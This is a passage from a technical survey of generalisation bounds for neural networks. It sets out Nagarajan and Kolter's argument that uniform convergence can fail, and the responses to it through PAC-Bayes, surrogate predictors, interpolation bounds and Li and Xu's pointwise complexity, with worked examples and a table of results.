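| Training set | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 | 0 |
| New examples | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 | 0.003% |
| Training set with its noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 | 100% |

The last row is the bad dataset, which keeps the signal and label of every training example and reverses the sign of the noise. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, this dataset is exactly as probable as the original.

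For any collection 𝒮 and any δ up to 1/4, if D is large enough, some training set in 𝒮 has a negated version that is also in 𝒮, and its classifier has a test error of at most ε but misclassifies every point in the negated set. Such a training set exists because the probabilities that a random training set fails each of these four conditions add up to less than 1. The classifier's test error and its error on the negated set differ by at least 1 − ε, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

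A standard norm-based calculation gives a similar value. The weight vector has length α = 6√m, the inputs have length B = √32 ≈ 5.7 and the training margin is γ = 36, so the linear bound αB/(γ√m) is about 0.94 for every m. The theorem implies that describing the learned weights more precisely than by their length would not help, even if one fixes the signal weights at their learned values and discards any set of noise weights of probability at most δ.

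### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the test on a trained ReLU network, using data with no separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the two classes are distributed uniformly on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 around the origin. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units by stochastic gradient descent on m examples, with m between 4,096 and 65,536. Its test error fell roughly as m^−0.5.

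The bad dataset comes from moving every training point radially onto the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label. It has the same distribution as the training set, but the network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points. The decision boundary bulges past the opposite sphere around each training point, though it usually runs between the two spheres around random points.

They conjecture that deep networks behave in the same way, with a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small, data-dependent distortions in regions that new inputs rarely hit. Compression, added noise or further optimisation may remove these distortions, which would explain why the tight bounds have mostly applied to modified networks.

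The example depends on the geometry, however. When the outer sphere has radius 2, the network classifies the moved points correctly, and the lower bound no longer holds. Nagarajan and Kolter reply, in an argument they call very informal, that practical bounds hold for a family of distributions, so some other pair of spheres might fit inside the distortions and make such a bound vacuous.

### Why PAC-Bayes bounds are included

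The sharp form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, which Dziugaite and Roy used, limits the difference between test error and training error in both directions. Its left side, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), is large whenever the randomised network's training error q and test error p are far apart, whichever is larger. PAC-Bayes bounds look like an exception only when they are stated as a limit on how far the test error can exceed the training error.

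The margin lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues applies this theorem to the margin loss of the noisy copies at γ/2. In the linear example with γ = 1, the fixed classifier has a margin of about −28 everywhere on the negated set, so all its noisy copies count as wrong and q = 1. On new data, p is at most the fixed classifier's margin loss at γ, which is 0.13%, so the left side is at least ln(1/0.0013) ≈ 6.6. The right side contains only the KL divergence, m and δ, so it is the same for both datasets. It is therefore at least 6.6 for the real training set as well, where the lemma's penalty is at least 2√(2 × 6.6) ≈ 7.3.

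A larger γ does not help. At γ = 30, no training example has a margin below γ/2 = 15, but nearly every new example does, and the penalty must be at least as large as the difference between those two fractions.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove a result of this kind for two ways of derandomising a PAC-Bayes bound. For the margin approach, the bound is at least 1 − 3.5ε. For bounds that instead add terms for the change in loss that the noise causes, the proven lower limit is weaker, about 0.22 when ε is small, but it still does not shrink with more data. They suspect, but do not prove, that no derandomised PAC-Bayes bound is purely one-sided.

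They also extend the argument to bounds whose value depends on the predictor, as Theorem 1's does through the norms of the weights. A valid two-sided bound for h must hold on nearly all datasets, including the bad dataset, so for most training sets the bound is at least 1 minus the test error.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only two-sided bounds. On the bad dataset, a classifier has a low test error and a high sample error, which does not matter for an upper bound on the test error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that a one-sided version of the argument cannot work. If an algorithm generalises well, one can take 𝒮 to be the training sets that lead to a low test error, and then no predictor in ℋ has a test error far above its error on any sample in 𝒮. But a useful proof would have to establish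 this one-sided bound without first knowing that the test error is low, and existing techniques bound the gap in both directions.

The results also do not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter exclude this case because networks also generalise without explicit regularisation.

### Bounding a simpler predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the theorem but apply uniform convergence to a surrogate Q, a possibly randomised predictor related to the trained one. For the trained predictor h, averaging over training sets S,

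$$\mathbb E\big[L_0(h)-\hat L_S(h)\big]=\mathbb E\big[L_0(h)-L_0(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[L_0(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat L_S(Q)-\hat L_S(h)\big]$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The surrogate may make more training errors than h, which the last term counts.

For the linear example, a natural surrogate is the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few weights, so the middle term is small. The first term is at most the probability that the noise weights change the prediction on a new input, which is 0.003% by the Gaussian calculation above. The bound uses uniform convergence for the signal and a separate calculation for the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same surrogate and objected that its bound would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree on whether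 an explanation may use uniform convergence for only part of the bound.

Negrea and colleagues also give a general way to build surrogates by keeping part of the training data fixed, redrawing the rest at random and retraining. The resulting randomised predictor has the same average test error as h, so the first term is zero.

They demonstrate this on inputs of 2d bits, where flipping all the bits of an input also flips its label. The learner classifies everything correctly except the flipped copies of its training inputs. These copies form a bad dataset, and the two-sided bound is nearly 1. If one forgets the first k bits of every training input, the surrogate errs on a given flipped copy with a probability of only about 2^−k. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is

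$$(m-1)\,2^{-2d}+2\sqrt{\ln 2}\;\sqrt{m\,\big((2d-k)m+1\big)}\;2^{-k}$$

For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, forgetting 10 bits gives a vacuous bound of 15, and forgetting 20 bits gives 1.4%.

The recipe is useless at both extremes. Forgetting nothing gives back h, and forgetting everything gives a Q that does not depend on the data, so the formula just restates the expected test error. A useful choice between them requires finding information that the predictor stores but does not need. This is easy in the bit example, which was designed to contain such information, but nobody has identified it in a trained deep network. The compression and surrogate certificates described earlier can be seen as practical attempts to do so.

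### Counting only predictors that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues keep the trained predictor and change the class of predictors. They study linear regression with squared error, in which each input has a few signal coordinates of variance 1 and very many junk coordinates with a total variance of λ. The labels contain noise of variance ν, so no predictor can have an expected error below ν. They take ŵ, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. If λ grows more slowly than m, the expected error of ŵ approaches ν, even though ŵ has fitted all the label noise.

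Two-sided uniform convergence cannot prove this. Over all weight vectors with norm at most ‖ŵ‖, the largest gap between training and test error goes to infinity, roughly as √(m/λ). Restricting the class to the algorithm's typical outputs still leaves a gap of at least 3ν. This is easiest to see without signal coordinates, where reversing the sign of all the junk coordinates gives an equally probable dataset. The predictor trained on that dataset outputs −y at each original training point with label y. Its squared error on the original data is therefore the average of (2y)², or 4ν, while its test error is ν.

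They require a small generalisation gap only for predictors with zero training error, as the classical theory of learning without label noise does. The predictor trained on reversed junk features does not fit the original data, so this excludes it.

The remaining class is small enough for an exact answer. Starting from ŵ, one can add any vector that leaves all the training predictions unchanged. Let κ be the largest increase in test error that such a vector of length 1 can cause, measured apart from the signal. For weight vectors of length at most α|ŵ| that fit the data, the worst test error is approximately

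$$\nu+\kappa\,(\alpha^2-1)\,|\hat w|^2$$

As m grows, κ behaves like λ/m and |ŵ|² like νm/λ. Their product tends to ν, so the worst error tends to α²ν, which is 1.21ν for a solution 10% longer than the shortest one. Low norm and a perfect fit together guarantee a low error here, though neither does alone.

This is a uniform convergence proof for a predictor that memorises noise. Its constants must be very precise, because a bound of 2ν would not show that the error approaches ν. The best general result of this type at the time had a constant of 200,000 and a factor of log³ m. In 2021, Koehler and co-workers extended the approach to Gaussian inputs with general covariance, still for linear regression. A comparable theorem for deep networks would need a sharp description of all the small-norm networks that fit the data.

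### Bounds without the algorithm or the distribution

In 2024 Gastpar and co-workers identified a different obstacle. They proved that when a model has many more parameters than training examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned predictor can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. The bound in Theorem 1 is computed only from these two inputs.

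A bound that uses only the predictor and the training set cannot be both valid and tight for every learning problem and algorithm. Consider two problems on the same huge finite set of inputs, with every true label fixed by a coin flip. In the first, the algorithm returns exactly the true labelling whatever data it receives, so its test error is 0. In the second, the algorithm memorises the training labels and flips new coins for all other inputs, so its test error is about 50%. In both problems the predictor is a random labelling that agrees with the training set, so the bound has the same distribution of values. To be valid for the memorising algorithm, it must usually be at least about 0.5, which is far too high for the other algorithm.

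Information about the algorithm would separate the two problems, but Gastpar and co-workers showed that it does not always make a tight bound possible. If an algorithm does well on certain families of distributions, a bound that holds for all distributions cannot be tight for that algorithm on all of them. A tight bound for deep networks therefore has to use properties of real data or be loose on other data.

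Algorithmic stability uses information about the algorithm by measuring how much the learned predictor changes when one training example is replaced. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) take the 2019 theorem as a reason to prefer stability. They argue that gradient descent generalises when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, because no single example then has much effect on the learned predictor.

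Their toy dataset has four training examples. Each has one private feature and one feature that all four share, and the two are equally predictive. The average gradient is four times larger for the shared feature, so training from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on it and 0.2 on each private feature. A new example with the shared feature and an unseen private one gets a score of 0.8 times the correct value. A model trained without the shared feature fits the training examples just as well but gives the new example a score of 0.

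After presenting the theorem, Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, also moves away from uniform convergence and estimates the test error from unlabelled data.

### A complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a bound that they describe as exponentially tighter than products of norms. It starts from a prior π over predictors. Around the trained predictor f, consider all predictors whose losses differ from those of f by at most ε in root mean square, measured on the training set and on new data together. If π(B) is the prior probability of this ball, then up to a constant and a small term for the confidence level,

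$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B)}}{m}}$$

This is a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior is the prior restricted to the ball, because the KL divergence between the two is exactly ln(1/π(B)). The ball also derandomises the bound, since every predictor in it has nearly the same average loss as f. The margin lemma instead requires noisy copies of f to agree with f on every possible input.

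For a fully connected network, Li and Xu compute this probability by changing the weights one layer at a time. The effect of a change in layer l then depends on the features that the trained network actually feeds into that layer, and not on the product of the earlier spectral norms. If the features vary substantially in only a few directions, most changes to the weights have little effect. The result is a complexity of about

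$$\sum_{l=1}^{d}(h_l+h_{l-1})\,r_l$$

where h_l is the width of layer l and r_l is roughly the number of directions that matter at resolution ε, times a logarithm. The term with h_l pays for the weights that act on these directions. The term with h_{l−1} pays for the directions themselves, which a prior fixed before training cannot contain. Norms and Lipschitz constants appear only inside the logarithm if the features have low rank or their variation falls off quickly across directions. Ledent and colleagues obtained a similar effect from low-rank weights, whereas this bound uses low-rank features.

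The main theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the network's output, and limits on how strongly later layers amplify a change. It needs no low-rank assumption, but its bound depends on the features of new data as well as those of the training set, so one cannot compute it from the training set alone. A second theorem removes this dependence on new data if the directions that look unimportant on the training set are also unimportant on new data, for all weights in the class at once. Li and Xu state as an open problem whether trained networks meet this condition.

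They cite the 2019 theorem as motivation, but their main text does not discuss its extension to predictor-specific bounds. Their theorems hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so they also apply to one minus the loss. This substitution reverses the sign of the gap and leaves the complexity unchanged, so the bounds are two-sided.

The general bound can nevertheless be small in the linear example. Suppose the prior puts all its probability on the classifier without noise weights. The trained classifier agrees with it on the whole training set and on 99.997% of new inputs, so a ball of radius 0.006 has prior probability 1 and the complexity is zero. On the negated dataset the two classifiers disagree everywhere, and the bound there is at least 1, as it must be. The 2019 extension does not apply to this bound, because it covers bounds that depend only on the predictor and this one also depends on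 the sample. But the bound is small only because the two classifiers agree on new inputs, which had to be proved separately in the surrogate argument.

The theorem for networks does not have this flexibility. For a single-layer network, the bound depends on the sample only through the strength of the variation in each direction. Negating the noise leaves this unchanged, so the bound is the same on the training set and the bad dataset. It must be nearly 1 or more on the bad dataset, so it is vacuous on the training set too. This does not contradict the claims of Li and Xu, who expect small values only when the features occupy few directions, because the inputs in the linear example vary in more directions than there are training examples.

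They evaluated the complexity on networks of increasing size, trained with weight decay. The table gives the smallest and largest network of each type. The last column is the square root of the ratio of the complexity to the number of training examples, which is the size of the bound's main term if its unspecified constant is 1.

| Network | Weights | Complexity | Generalisation gap | √(complexity/m) |
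|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.1% | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 2.1% | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8% | 7 |

The complexity falls as the networks grow, while the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues rises from about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ on the MNIST networks. The fall broadly matches the shrinking generalisation gap for the ResNets, but on MNIST the gap shows no clear trend with width. Li and Xu chose ε separately for each network to minimise the bound, so a lower complexity can result from a coarser resolution as well as from simpler features.

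All the values are vacuous. The complexity is smaller than the number of weights only for the widest MNIST network, and it is larger for all six ResNets. The calculation used the product of spectral norms instead of the sharper limits on amplification, and treated the ResNets as fully connected networks.
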